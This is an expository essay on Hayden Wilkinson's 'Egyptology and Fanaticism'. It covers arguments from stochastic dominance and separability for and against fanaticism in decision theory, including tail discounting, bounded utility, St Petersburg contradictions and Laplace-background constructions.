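# Hayden Wilkinson's "Egyptology and Fanaticism" and the separability argument against anti-fanatical decision rules

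## Fanaticism, the rules that avoid it, and the objection from ancient Egypt

An old problem in decision theory, the study of how to rank choices whose results are uncertain, concerns very small chances of very large gains. Suppose one charity will certainly save one person's life, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of people and will otherwise save nobody. On several standard theories, the second charity is the better choice if that number is large enough, and it remains better if the chance falls to one in a trillion, as long as the number rises to match. Many philosophers treat this as a reason to reject the theories. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson (2023) defends the verdict. Wilkinson argues that anyone who thinks some chances are too small for any prize to compensate must sometimes let a present-day choice depend on events it cannot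 affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford first released the paper as Working Paper 12-2023, and *Philosophical Studies* later published it (Wilkinson 2024, vol. 181, pp. 1903–1923).

Wilkinson's subject is moral value, meaning how good the world turns out to be. Wilkinson uses "outcome" to mean a complete history of the world, including every event that matters morally. An option is a possible choice, described by the outcome it gives in each state of the world. Each state has a probability that does not depend on the choice. Wilkinson leaves open whether these probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, the degrees of belief that the evidence supports, or physical chances. The argument assumes a scale that measures how much better one outcome is than another. In the examples below, each life saved counts as 1.

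Fanaticism is a claim about pairs of options with this shape:

| | probability ε | probability 1 − ε |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | V | 0 |
| Safe | v | v |

Fanaticism holds that for any sure finite good v, and any probability ε above zero, some finite V is large enough that Risky, which offers V with probability ε, is better than Safe, which guarantees v. V is chosen after v and ε are fixed, so fanaticism does not imply that any single prize is worth every gamble. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same claim "recklessness". An anti-fanatical rule is any decision rule on which fanaticism is false.

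The simplest argument for fanaticism uses expected value theory, which ranks options by the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Risky has expected value εV and Safe has v, so Risky is better whenever V exceeds v/ε. In the opening case, that means any V above a million lives. Kosonen gives a more extreme example in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. A probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives is worth ten lives in expectation, so it is better than saving one life for certain.

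Philosophers disagree about how much the oddity of that verdict should count against it. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment he cites, many respondents rated an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett (2024) grants that first impressions can mislead but finds that the conviction against fanaticism grows stronger on reflection. The experiments bear only loosely on this dispute, because they show people neglecting chances of 1 percent, which is plainly a mistake, and the dispute is over whether neglecting a chance of 10⁻²⁶ is also a mistake.

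### Why risk aversion is no escape

Expected utility theory allows for caution in a way that expected value theory does not. It replaces the value of each outcome with a utility, a number that rises with value but need not rise in proportion to it. If each further life adds less utility than the one before, a sure thing beats any gamble with the same expected value, which is what risk aversion usually means.

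But this kind of caution only increases the number of lives the gamble must offer. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is the square root of n. One sure life scores 1, and a one-in-a-million chance of saving N lives scores √N divided by a million, so the gamble wins once N passes a trillion. With the more cautious utility function log₂(1 + n), the gamble needs about 2 to the power of a million lives, a number with over 300,000 digits. Fanaticism requires only that some finite number be enough, so any expected utility theory whose utilities grow without limit implies it.

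The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a different account of caution, risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Beckstead and Thomas regard as the best-defended alternative. Buchak separates how much a person values an outcome from their attitude to risk, and uses a risk function r to transform the probabilities. A gamble with probability p of a prize y and nothing otherwise scores r(p) × u(y), where u(y) is the utility of the prize. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which shrinks one in a million to one in a trillion. This penalizes long shots heavily, but the penalty does not depend on the size of the prize. If r is continuous and always increasing, as Buchak thinks any rational risk attitude must be, then r(p) is above zero for every p above zero. With unbounded utility, a large enough prize therefore outweighs the penalty.

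One could let r equal zero for some probabilities above zero, and Wilkinson notes in the earlier paper that this version avoids fanaticism. But it does so by ignoring small chances, rather than through ordinary aversion to risk.

### Bounded utility and tail discounting

Bounded utility does avoid fanaticism. It assigns outcomes a utility that keeps rising with their value but never passes some limit. Economists, including Kenneth Arrow, have often favoured it. Take u(n) = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of lives saved. Saving one life for certain scores 0.5, two 0.75 and ten about 0.999, and no number reaches 1. A one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives, however large, therefore scores less than 0.000001, far below the 0.5 for saving one life for certain.

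The ceiling applies to utility but need not apply to value. A defender can agree that the billionth life saved matters morally as much as the first, and still hold that it should carry less weight in a choice under risk. Barrett, who also rejects fanaticism, leaves open whether this is any less arbitrary than valuing the billionth life less.

How cautious a bounded utility function is depends on how fast it approaches its ceiling. The function above is far too cautious, because even a coin toss for a billion lives scores just under 0.5 and so ranks below one sure life. The function u(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/1,000,000) rises more slowly. On it, one sure life scores about 0.00000069 and a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million lives scores about 0.00000075, so the gamble ranks slightly higher. If the chance is only one in ten million, the gamble ranks below the sure life however many lives it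 could save. Fanaticism is false on both functions, but the second still ranks some gambles that look fanatical above the safe option, a possibility that Kosonen also points out.

Ceilings can also rule out gambles that seem sensible. In one of Barrett's cases, a donor can save a thousand lives for certain or fund research with a 90 percent chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research seems clearly better, but the first function scores a thousand lives at almost exactly 1 and the research at no more than 0.9, so it favors the certain thousand lives. This happens because a ceiling limits the weight of enormous gains even when they are likely.

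Tail discounting leaves values unchanged but ignores very small probabilities. The idea goes back at least to 1714, when Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero in a letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently revived it. The simplest version, which ignores every outcome whose own probability is tiny, does not work. If a person will receive a randomly chosen length of happy life between zero and one year, each exact length has probability zero, so the rule would ignore them all.

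Beckstead and Thomas worked out a version without that flaw, though they do not accept the approach themselves. Their version sets a probability threshold. It sets aside an option's best outcomes if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and its worst outcomes if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. It then ranks options by the expected value of what remains, using the excluded outcomes only to break ties. A variant, difference-making discounting, applies the threshold to the difference an act makes rather than to the total outcome.

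Barrett lists proposed thresholds that are very far apart, from 1 in 10,000 (Buffon, 1777) and 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet, 1785) to 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 2 × 10¹⁵ (Monton). In the opening case, Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds exclude the one-in-a-million chance, so saving one life for certain is better. Monton's threshold does not exclude it, so the gamble is better if it could save more than about a million people. Monton's threshold does exclude a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which is the chance of success in another of Barrett's cases, where the choice is between a gamble on 10²⁷ happy lives and saving a thousand lives for certain. Expected value theory treats that gamble as equal to saving a billion lives for certain. If the threshold excludes the chance of success, the gamble is worth nothing except as a tie-breaker.

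### Stochastic dominance

Wilkinson's argument also needs stochastic dominance, a principle about risk that both sides can accept. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Two options are equally good if they have the same chance of reaching each level.

Barrett illustrates it with a fair coin. Option P saves 10 lives on heads and 5 on tails. Option Q saves 4 on heads and 9 on tails.

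| Chance of saving at least | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 4 lives | 1 | 1 |
| 5 lives | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 |
| 9 lives | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 lives | 1/2 | 0 |

P's chance of reaching a given level is never lower than Q's and is higher at two levels, so P is better, even though Q would save four more people if the coin landed tails. Only the chances of reaching each level count, not which side of the coin leads to which result.

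Stochastic dominance is a weak principle, which is why it is so widely accepted. It does not rank saving one person for certain against a small chance of saving a million, because the first option is more likely to save at least one person and the second is more likely to save at least a million. Expected value theory, expected utility theory with bounded utility, and tail discounting all satisfy the principle. An argument for fanaticism that uses it therefore requires other premises, and Wilkinson takes one from population ethics.

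### From averageism to risky options

Averageism is the view that the value of an outcome depends on the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Jeff McMahan raised an objection to views of this kind in 1981, and Derek Parfit made it well known in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose someone must decide whether to create a new person with a welfare of 5, and the choice affects nobody else.

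| Who else ever lives | Average without the new person | Average with the new person |
|---|---|---|
| Two people at 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Two people at 4 and two ancient Egyptians at 10 | 7 | 6.6 |

If the Egyptians never lived, the new person raises the average and makes the world better, but if they lived well, the same life lowers the average and makes the world worse. The only difference is a fact about people who died thousands of years ago. An averageist would therefore need to study Egyptology to know whether to have a child, which most ethicists have found absurd. A view that adds up welfare avoids the problem because the new person contributes 5 in both rows.

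Wilkinson expresses the idea behind the objection using an operation, ⊕. For two outcomes A and C, A⊕C is an outcome that contains everything morally significant in both. Where their histories conflict, the combined outcome can include duplicates. For example, if Nelson dies at Trafalgar in one history and survives in the other, the combined history can contain a Nelson who survives and a morally equivalent person who dies. The principle is that A is at least as good as B exactly when A⊕C is at least as good as B⊕C. If betterness depends only on people's welfare, and a few further assumptions hold, such as that it doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare, the principle implies that the value of A⊕C is the value of A plus the value of C.

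The same operation extends to options. In each state of the world, X⊕Z gives the outcome of X combined with the outcome of Z. If X is worth 5 when a fair coin lands heads and 10 when it lands tails, and Z is worth 1 on heads and 2 on tails, then X⊕Z is worth 6 on heads and 12 on tails. If Z were instead worth 2 on heads and 1 on tails, X⊕Z would be worth 7 on heads and 11 on tails. Z has the same chances of the same values in both cases, so the combined option depends not only on those chances but also on which outcomes of Z occur with which outcomes of X.

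Let X and Y be two options open to someone today, leaving out what happened in ancient Egypt, and let Z cover those events. Z is part of the background, the part of the world that the choice does not affect. It may be uncertain, since nobody knows exactly how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Someone who cares about the value of the whole world has to compare X⊕Z with Y⊕Z, but it seems that the answer should match the comparison of X with Y.

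This objection goes further than the one to averageism, which concerned what actually happened in Egypt. Here, changing only someone's uncertainty about Egypt could alter the ranking. In the 2020 paper, Wilkinson allowed that this problem is perhaps less devastating, since a person may know enough about Egypt to rule out the troublesome kinds of uncertainty, but still thought it absurd enough to make accepting fanaticism preferable. The principle that rules it out is full separability, on which adding the same background Z to two options X and Y never changes their ranking. That is, for any Z, X⊕Z is at least as good as Y⊕Z if and only if X is at least as good as Y.

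## The argument from full separability, and the contradiction in its premises

Full separability, combined with stochastic dominance, seems to imply fanaticism, even though it may look too modest to settle anything about tiny probabilities. Nick Beckstead gave an early version of the argument in a 2013 dissertation, assuming the axioms of expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas later dropped that assumption and relied on judgments about particular cases. Wilkinson adapts their argument so that it rests on general principles.

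### From separability to fanaticism

Let X and Y be two options open to someone today. The background B is an event that may have happened by the Nile several thousand years ago. The probability p is larger than ε, and the prize V is at least v. With the remaining probability, 1 − p − ε, every row of the table is worth 0.

| | probability p | probability ε |
|---|---|---|
| X | V | 0 |
| Y | 0 | v |
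| B | v | 0 |
| X⊕B | V + v | 0 |
| Y⊕B | v | v |

X offers at least as large a prize as Y with a higher probability, so X is better by stochastic dominance. Full separability then implies that X⊕B is better than Y⊕B. Y⊕B yields v with probability p + ε, while X⊕B yields the larger amount V + v with the slightly lower probability p. The two principles therefore imply that a large enough increase in a prize always makes up for a small fall in its probability.

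Repeating this step leads to fanaticism. If p is 0.6, ε is 0.4, and V and v are both 1, then Y⊕B saves one life for certain and X⊕B saves two lives with probability 0.6, so X⊕B is better. By the same reasoning, a 0.36 chance of saving four lives is better than a 0.6 chance of saving two. Each further step doubles the prize and multiplies its probability by 0.6. After 28 steps, the prize is about 268 million lives and its probability is about six in ten million. If betterness is transitive, meaning that L is better than N whenever L is better than M and M is better than N, this gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Longer chains can bring the probability as close to zero as we like.

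Beckstead and Thomas tell a story with much gentler steps. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to trade it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and dies that night. Each trade looks good, but accepting them all looks reckless. The only options are to accept the final gamble, to refuse some trade however large the new prize, or to deny that betterness is transitive. Some philosophers deny transitivity, but Wilkinson assumes it.

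A transitive anti-fanatical rule must reject some step in the chain. Suppose the rule is tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million, p is 0.9 in a million, and ε is 0.2 in a million. Y⊕B has a 1.1-in-a-million chance of v, which the rule counts. X⊕B has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of V + v, which the rule ignores, so Y⊕B ranks higher however large V is. Without the Egyptian event, the rule ignores both prizes, uses expected value to break the tie, and ranks X above Y.

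Beckstead and Thomas place the background in a distant galaxy and choose more extreme numbers. In their case, an anti-fanatical rule implies that it is not better to create a trillion times as many good lives with a trillion times the probability. The rule implies this because of lives in the other galaxy that the choice cannot affect.

### A proof with five states

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, gives a shorter proof that doesn't need the chain. Barrett illustrates it with five equally likely states. The option called Fanatical saves 1,000 lives in one state and nobody in the others, while Moderate saves one life in every state. A one-in-five chance is far too high to raise worries about fanaticism, but using only five states keeps the table small.

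| | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatical | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fanatical ⊕ Background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate ⊕ Background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

From worst to best, the totals in the last two rows are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 for Fanatical, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for Moderate. Fanatical is at least as likely as Moderate to reach every level and more likely to reach levels above 5, so it is better by stochastic dominance when the background is added. Full separability then implies that it is also better without the background.

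Any prize above 5 would have been enough. For a one-in-a-million gamble, the same construction uses a million equally likely states and a background that runs from 0 to 999,999, and the gamble is better if its prize is above a million lives, the same minimum that expected value theory sets. This proof does not depend on a chain of comparisons, so denying transitivity does not block it. Neither does Barrett's answer to the chain, which is to treat the threshold for negligible probabilities as vague.

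The bounded utility function u(n) = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ from the previous section shows how the ranking changes. These are the expected utilities:

| | Fanatical | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the background | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| With the background | 0.8125 | 0.80625 |

The background alone has an expected utility of 0.6125. Fanatical adds 0.2, the same as its expected utility without the background, because its prize comes in the state where the background is worth nothing. Moderate adds only 0.19375, because in four of the five states the background already contains lives, so one more adds less utility. Someone who follows this rule should therefore choose Moderate if the background is empty, and Fanatical if it has the five possible values in the table.

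Tail discounting also reverses its ranking when the background is added. Without the background, a threshold of 0.25, chosen to suit these large probabilities, excludes Fanatical's prize, so the rule ranks Moderate higher. With the background, the rule excludes each option's best and worst totals. Both options are left with totals of 2, 3 and 4, and expected value breaks the tie in favor of Fanatical.

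### Two equally good gambles

Russell shows that the argument's two main premises contradict each other, even though the argument seems to leave anti-fanatics with a choice between giving up stochastic dominance and letting Egyptology influence their decisions. The proof adapts a 2009 result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which Goodsell (2020) applied to population ethics in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*.

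It uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Every possible payoff is finite, but each contributes 1 to the expected value (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so the total is infinite.

Wilkinson presents the contradiction with two options, H and T, which both depend on an extra flip of a fair coin. H gives the game if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and T does the reverse. The rows below show the first three payoffs on each side, and the pattern continues forever.

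| Extra coin | Probability | H | T | H⊕H | T⊕H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| heads | 1/8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| heads | 1/16 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| tails | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| tails | 1/8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| tails | 1/16 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

H and T have the same chances of the same payoffs, so by stochastic dominance they are equally good. Adding H as a background to both should leave them equally good, according to full separability. But grouping equal payoffs together gives a different result:

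| | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H⊕H | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| T⊕H | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

The two rows differ only in the first column, where T⊕H yields 2 and H⊕H yields 0. T⊕H is therefore better by stochastic dominance, which contradicts full separability.

The contradiction depends on the game having no largest prize. Suppose the game stopped after three flips and paid nothing if none of them landed heads. H⊕H would then pay 4, 8 or 16 with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and T⊕H would pay 2, 4 or 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Both would have an expected value of 3, and neither would dominate, because only H⊕H could pay 16 but T⊕H would be more likely to pay at least 2. In the endless game, T⊕H gives the same chance as H⊕H of each prize from 4 upwards, plus a 1/2 chance of 2.

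Russell's own version derives the contradiction from two uses of separability. Let W be a St Petersburg game whose outcomes are numbers of happy lives. Two lotteries, J and K, depend on W's result and an extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, J yields 1 and K yields twice W's result minus 1. If it lands tails, they swap. Taken alone, J and K each have probability 1/2 of yielding 1, 1/4 of yielding 3, 1/8 of yielding 7, and so on. Each outcome is one life fewer than W yields at the same probability, so W is better than either. By full separability, W⊕W is better than J⊕W, which is better than J⊕K. But J and K together always yield twice W's result, so W⊕W would have to be better than an option that gives the same total in every state.

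### What the contradiction refutes

Wilkinson introduces the case of H and T as a conflict between fanaticism and the other principles, but the comparison requires only that payoffs add up and have no upper limit. Given such payoffs, stochastic dominance and full separability cannot both be true, whether or not fanaticism is true. The chain argument and the five-state proof are valid, but they cannot support their conclusion, because anything follows from premises that contradict each other.

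One response is to give up stochastic dominance. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane concluded that two options can differ in value even if they have the same chances of the same payoffs. Here, it would then matter morally whether a prize depends on heads or on tails, which Russell finds untenable. Russell also defends the other part of the principle, that an option certain to turn out better is better, on the grounds that the point of ranking options is to get better outcomes. Wilkinson notes that a version of regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, keeps full separability but violates both stochastic dominance and transitivity. Russell and Wilkinson both keep stochastic dominance, which is the more plausible choice. Wilkinson therefore gives up full separability, but Russell does not rule it out.

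Another response is to deny that value adds up without limit. Russell's general theorem assumes that a large enough gain in one part of the world can always make up for a loss in another. If each part has a ceiling on its value, that assumption fails, and dominance and full separability can both hold. But this does not rescue the argument for fanaticism, because Russell proves that, given two further assumptions about how outcomes compare, dominance and full separability together imply that fanaticism is false.

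Fanatics who accept unlimited value and stochastic dominance must therefore also let ancient Egypt affect some of their choices. In Goodsell's example, God long ago tossed a coin until it landed tails, which took n tosses, and then pressed a red or a blue button at random. Someone today must choose whether 2ⁿ children will exist if God pressed red or if God pressed blue. In ancient Egypt, Ramesses II faced a similar choice about Egyptian children, who would live cut off from the rest of history. If Ramesses chose blue and the children's lives would be good, red is now the better choice, for the same reason that T⊕H is better than H⊕H. No possible child has a better chance of existing, or of living well, on one choice than on the other. Goodsell concludes that Parfit's Egyptology objection to averageism is "indecisive".

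Beckstead and Thomas allow in a footnote that "modest violations" of separability may be acceptable, and rest their case on the "dramatic violations" to which anti-fanatical rules lead. Russell replies that if separability is false in general, we should lose much of our confidence in intuitions about particular cases. The reply has force, since ranking T⊕H above H⊕H because of a remote, unaffected gamble would have seemed just as absurd before anyone saw the proof. Still, the known contradictions all involve infinitely many possible payoffs, while the galaxy case involves only a few, so one could try to keep separability for finite cases.

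### Finite separability

Finite Separability applies only when the background has finitely many possible outcomes. Russell's version, Simple Separability, places the same limit on the two options and is consistent with stochastic dominance. Expected value theory satisfies both principles in such cases because the expected value of X⊕Z is the sum of the expected values of X and Z. The same background therefore adds the same amount to each option's expected value.

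The restricted principle still yields fanaticism, because it applies to the chain argument, where the background has two possible values. It also covers Barrett's example, where the background has five. It does not apply when H is the background, because H has infinitely many possible payoffs. The proof of the contradiction therefore no longer works, and the restriction formally repairs the argument.

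But Russell doubts that anything supports the restricted principle without also supporting the full one. The reason for ignoring ancient Egypt was that nothing done today can affect it, and this is just as true if there are infinitely many ways it might have gone. Since this reason also supports the full principle, which fails if value is unlimited, it cannot simply be reused to support the narrower one. Russell leaves open whether finite separability is true. Goodsell makes a similar point about a principle of population ethics that also fails in infinite cases, but is a little more hopeful, observing that a core idea can hold even when its most general statement fails.

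Wilkinson adds that finite separability would not give people what they wanted from separability. It allows a choice today to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game, which seems at least as absurd as letting it depend on a finite gamble. A reasonable person may have to assign a nonzero probability to her having played, so one cannot dismiss the case as imaginary. Even someone certain that the total value of events in ancient Egypt lay between 0 and 1,000 would face infinitely many possible values, so the principle would not apply, and Barrett calls it "toothless in practice".

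The range from 0 to 1,000 is the less serious of these problems. With a bounded background, expected value theory satisfies separability for any two options with finite expected values, even if the background has infinitely many possible values. One could therefore extend the restricted principle to bounded backgrounds without bringing back the contradiction. This extension would not cover Nefertiti's game, or distant civilizations whose possible value has no clear upper limit, and it would need its own justification. Wilkinson instead restricts separability to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of both options, which excludes H as a background because the same coin determines the payoffs of H and T.

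## Wilkinson's repair: separability for independent backgrounds

Under independent separability, adding a background Z to two options X and Y never changes their ranking, as long as the value of Z is probabilistically independent of both. Independence means that learning how X or Y turned out would reveal nothing about the value of Z. Wilkinson thinks present-day choices are typically independent of events in ancient Egypt in this sense.

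H therefore cannot be the background for H and T, since it is not independent of itself. Suppose instead that the background is a separate St Petersburg game with its own coins. Combining that game with H or with T gives the same chances of the same totals, so dominance and separability both imply that the two combinations are equally good.

Wilkinson writes that independent separability, dominance and fanaticism seem perfectly compatible. One can prove this if the ranking of options depends only on the probabilities of their total values and may leave some pairs unranked. On one such ranking, X is at least as good as Y whenever adding some independent background to both would make X at least as likely as Y to reach every level of total value. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) point out in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that adding further independent uncertainty never destroys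 such an advantage. It follows that the ranking is transitive and satisfies both dominance and independent separability. It also satisfies fanaticism, by the construction in Wilkinson's new argument.

A new argument is needed because the old ones don't work under the restriction. In the five-state table, for instance, the background is worth nothing exactly when Fanatical succeeds, so the two are not independent.

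### How a wide background creates dominance

Suppose Safe yields 1 for certain, while Risky yields 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Neither dominates the other. Now add an independent background with a Laplace distribution of scale 5. Its probability density peaks at 0 and halves about every 3.5 units in both directions, so the background has no best or worst possible value.

| Chance of a total of at least | Safe ⊕ Background | Risky ⊕ Background |
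|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.9446 | 0.9456 |
| 0 | 0.591 | 0.598 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.342 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.107 |

Risky is ahead at these levels and at every other level. Both options reach a target total if the background alone reaches it. If the background falls short, Safe makes up the difference only when the shortfall is 1 or less. Risky makes it up when the shortfall is 20 or less and the gamble pays off. The gamble pays off with probability 0.2, so Risky is ahead whenever a shortfall of 20 or less is more than five times as likely as a shortfall of 1 or less. It is about 5.4 times as likely for every target at or below zero, and the ratio is higher for targets above zero.

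Risky ⊕ Background is therefore better by stochastic dominance. Independent separability then implies that Risky is better than Safe without the background.

The same method works for probabilities small enough to matter for fanaticism. When comparing a sure good v with a chance ε of a prize, a Laplace background of scale v/ε is wide enough, provided the prize is large enough. For example, a background of scale one million is enough to show that a one-in-a-million chance of some finite number of lives is better than one life for certain.

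A footnote in Wilkinson's accepted manuscript makes a slightly stronger claim, that a background of scale v/ε is enough for any prize above v/ε. This claim fails in the example, where v/ε is 5. With a background of scale 5 and a prize of 10, Risky has a 0.586 chance of a total of at least 0 and Safe has a 0.591 chance, so Risky does not dominate. A background of scale 10 restores dominance, with chances of 0.563 for Risky and 0.548 for Safe. At scale 5, the prize must be above about 11.8. The error does not affect the argument, because fanaticism requires only that some finite prize be large enough.

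The background's shape matters as well as its width. If it had a worst possible value, Safe ⊕ Background could never fall below that value plus 1, but Risky ⊕ Background could, so Risky could not dominate. A normal distribution has no worst value but also fails, because its tails thin out too fast. For a target far below the average, a shortfall of 20 or less is almost certain to be 1 or less, so the ratio drops towards 1. Pomatto and colleagues show that thick tails are necessary for this effect, though the thick-tailed part can have a very small weight in a distribution that is otherwise normal.

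This makes ancient Egypt a poor example of the background the argument needs, because the suffering of a finite population over a few thousand years had some limit. Wilkinson's Egypt is hypothetical, and for any given amount of suffering, there is some chance that it contained more. Such a case is enough for a principle meant to hold for all independent backgrounds, but the principle loses some of the familiarity of the original example.

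### Almost all of expected value theory

Wilkinson takes the mathematics from Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), which gives a general condition for a background to create dominance. In the example with a prize of 20, Risky is 0.2 more likely than Safe to reach each level between 1 and 20, an advantage of 0.2 × 19 = 3.8. It is 0.8 less likely to reach each level between 0 and 1, a disadvantage of 0.8. The advantage is 4.75 times the disadvantage and exceeds it by 3, which is also the difference in expected value. Tarsney proves that Risky ⊕ Background dominates if the background's density never changes by a factor of 4.75 or more over a distance of 20, the range of the possible payoffs. A Laplace background meets this condition if its scale is above about 12.8. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which is why a scale of 5 also works.

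Stretching such a background makes its density change more slowly, so the required ratio falls towards 1. Any option with a higher expected value therefore dominates once the background is wide enough. Pomatto and colleagues independently proved that a suitable background exists for any two options with finite, unequal expected values. They also proved that no independent background can make the option with the lower expected value dominate.

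Together with independent separability, this implies almost all of expected value theory, not just fanaticism. If X has a higher expected value than Y, some independent background makes X dominate Y, so X is better. Wilkinson notes that the premises do not imply all of the theory's verdicts that two options are equally good. They also leave open many comparisons between options whose expected values are infinite or undefined, such as St Petersburg games.

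The argument therefore counts against ordinary risk aversion, even where no probability is small. It implies that a 50% chance of saving 21 lives is better than saving ten for certain. Someone who accepts fanaticism but takes utility to be the square root of the number of lives saved must also reject one of the premises, because saving ten for certain then has an expected utility of 3.16 and the gamble has only 2.29.

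A background doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect. One of Tarsney's examples compares doing nothing with an option that causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p. Expected value theory favors the second option if p is above 0.25. With a Laplace background of scale 167, dominance favors it if p is above about 0.2523. In an example from Pomatto and colleagues, a bettor wins $12 or loses $10 on a fair coin toss, and a background with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough for accepting the bet to dominate refusing it.

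This strength makes the argument easier to resist. Someone who is confident that ten lives for certain are better than a coin toss for 21 has a reason to reject independent separability that doesn't depend on intuitions about tiny probabilities. Wilkinson accepts the implication, writing at the end of *In defence of fanaticism* that "we might as well accept expected value theory too". But he then has to persuade everyone who thinks moderate caution is reasonable, and they outnumber those who reject fanaticism.

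### Four reasons to accept the narrower principle

Wilkinson needs a reason to accept independent separability that does not also support full separability, which the case of H and T refutes. One possible reason is that dominance and transitivity are more plausible than full separability. The three cannot all be true, so we should keep the first two and as much separability as they allow.

This is a good reason to weaken full separability, but it does not show how far to weaken it. Finite separability is consistent with dominance, but so is a much weaker principle that Wilkinson calls Background Independence, on which adding a known amount to both options never changes their ranking. Tail discounting satisfies this principle because adding the same amount to every outcome does not change which outcomes fall in the tails. An anti-fanatic could therefore agree with Wilkinson's reasoning but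 accept only Background Independence.

Hedging is another possible explanation for why separability holds only for independent backgrounds. Let H* pay 1 if a coin lands heads and T* pay 1 if it lands tails. With H* as the background, choosing H* doubles the bet, giving 2 or nothing, while choosing T* gives 1 for certain. The background has made one option riskier than the other, so it seems reasonable for the ranking to change. An independent background cannot double or cancel a bet in this way.

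Wilkinson rejects this defense because the resulting principle allows almost no caution about risk. If H*⊕H* paid 2.01 instead of 2, its expected value would be 1.005, and the premises would imply that it is better than a guaranteed payoff of 1. Someone who restricts separability out of respect for hedging cannot then use the restricted principle to show that hedging is not worth even a 0.005 loss in expected value.

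The Sure Thing Principle looks more promising. In the version Wilkinson considers, X is at least as good as Y if it is at least as good given every possible answer to some question, and better if it is also better given at least one answer. The question may have infinitely many answers. To derive independent separability, we can take the question to be how the background turned out. Given any answer, X⊕Z and Y⊕Z are X and Y with the same known amount added, so by Background Independence they rank the same way as X and Y. The reasoning does not extend to full separability, because if the background is correlated with the options, learning how it turned out also changes the probabilities of X's and Y's outcomes.

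But this version of the Sure Thing Principle conflicts with fanaticism. Wilkinson uses an argument from Russell and the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs about two St Petersburg games with separate coins. The games have the same chances of the same payoffs, so by dominance they are equally good. Whatever the first game pays, whether 2, 4, 8 or more, the amount is finite, and the second game is better because its expected value is still infinite. The Sure Thing Principle then implies that the second game is better than the first, which contradicts their being equally good. For some fanatical theories, the prizes must grow faster to produce this result, but the reasoning is the same.

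### The Indology argument and the "same-but-shifted" principle

A similar conflict undermines an argument that Wilkinson had earlier considered even stronger than the one from Egyptology. It concerns the Indus Valley civilization, which flourished from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and about which we know less than about Egypt. Suppose fanaticism is false and Risky is no better than Safe. If our uncertainty about the Indus Valley has the right shape, Risky ⊕ Background is still better by dominance. Years of research in Indology could replace that uncertainty with a known value. Whatever that value was, Risky would then be no better than Safe, by Background Independence. An anti-fanatic would thus have to choose Risky while knowing that every possible discovery would remove the reason for doing so, which Wilkinson called "deeply irrational".

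The argument relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection, which says that X is not better than Y overall if there is some question such that X is not better than Y given any of its answers. Russell proves that, given dominance, this principle is incompatible with fanaticism. Take one St Petersburg game that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, and an independent one that pays 3, 5, 9 and so on with the same probabilities. The second is better by dominance. But once we learn what the second game paid, the first, whose result is still unknown, is better than that finite amount. Fanatics must therefore also make choices that they know they would regret whatever they learned, which is a version of the real oddity that the Indology argument identifies in anti-fanatical rules.

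Wilkinson's final justification keeps only the part of this reasoning that fanatics can accept. The Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle applies when each answer to a question leaves the same pair of options, except that every payoff is raised or lowered by the same amount. If X is at least as good as Y whatever the answer, X is at least as good overall. In the example with the Laplace background, if the background is worth 3, the choice is between 4 for certain and a 0.2 chance of 23, with 3 otherwise. If it is worth −7, every payoff is 10 lower, so the choice is between −6 for certain and a 0.2 chance of 13, with −7 otherwise.

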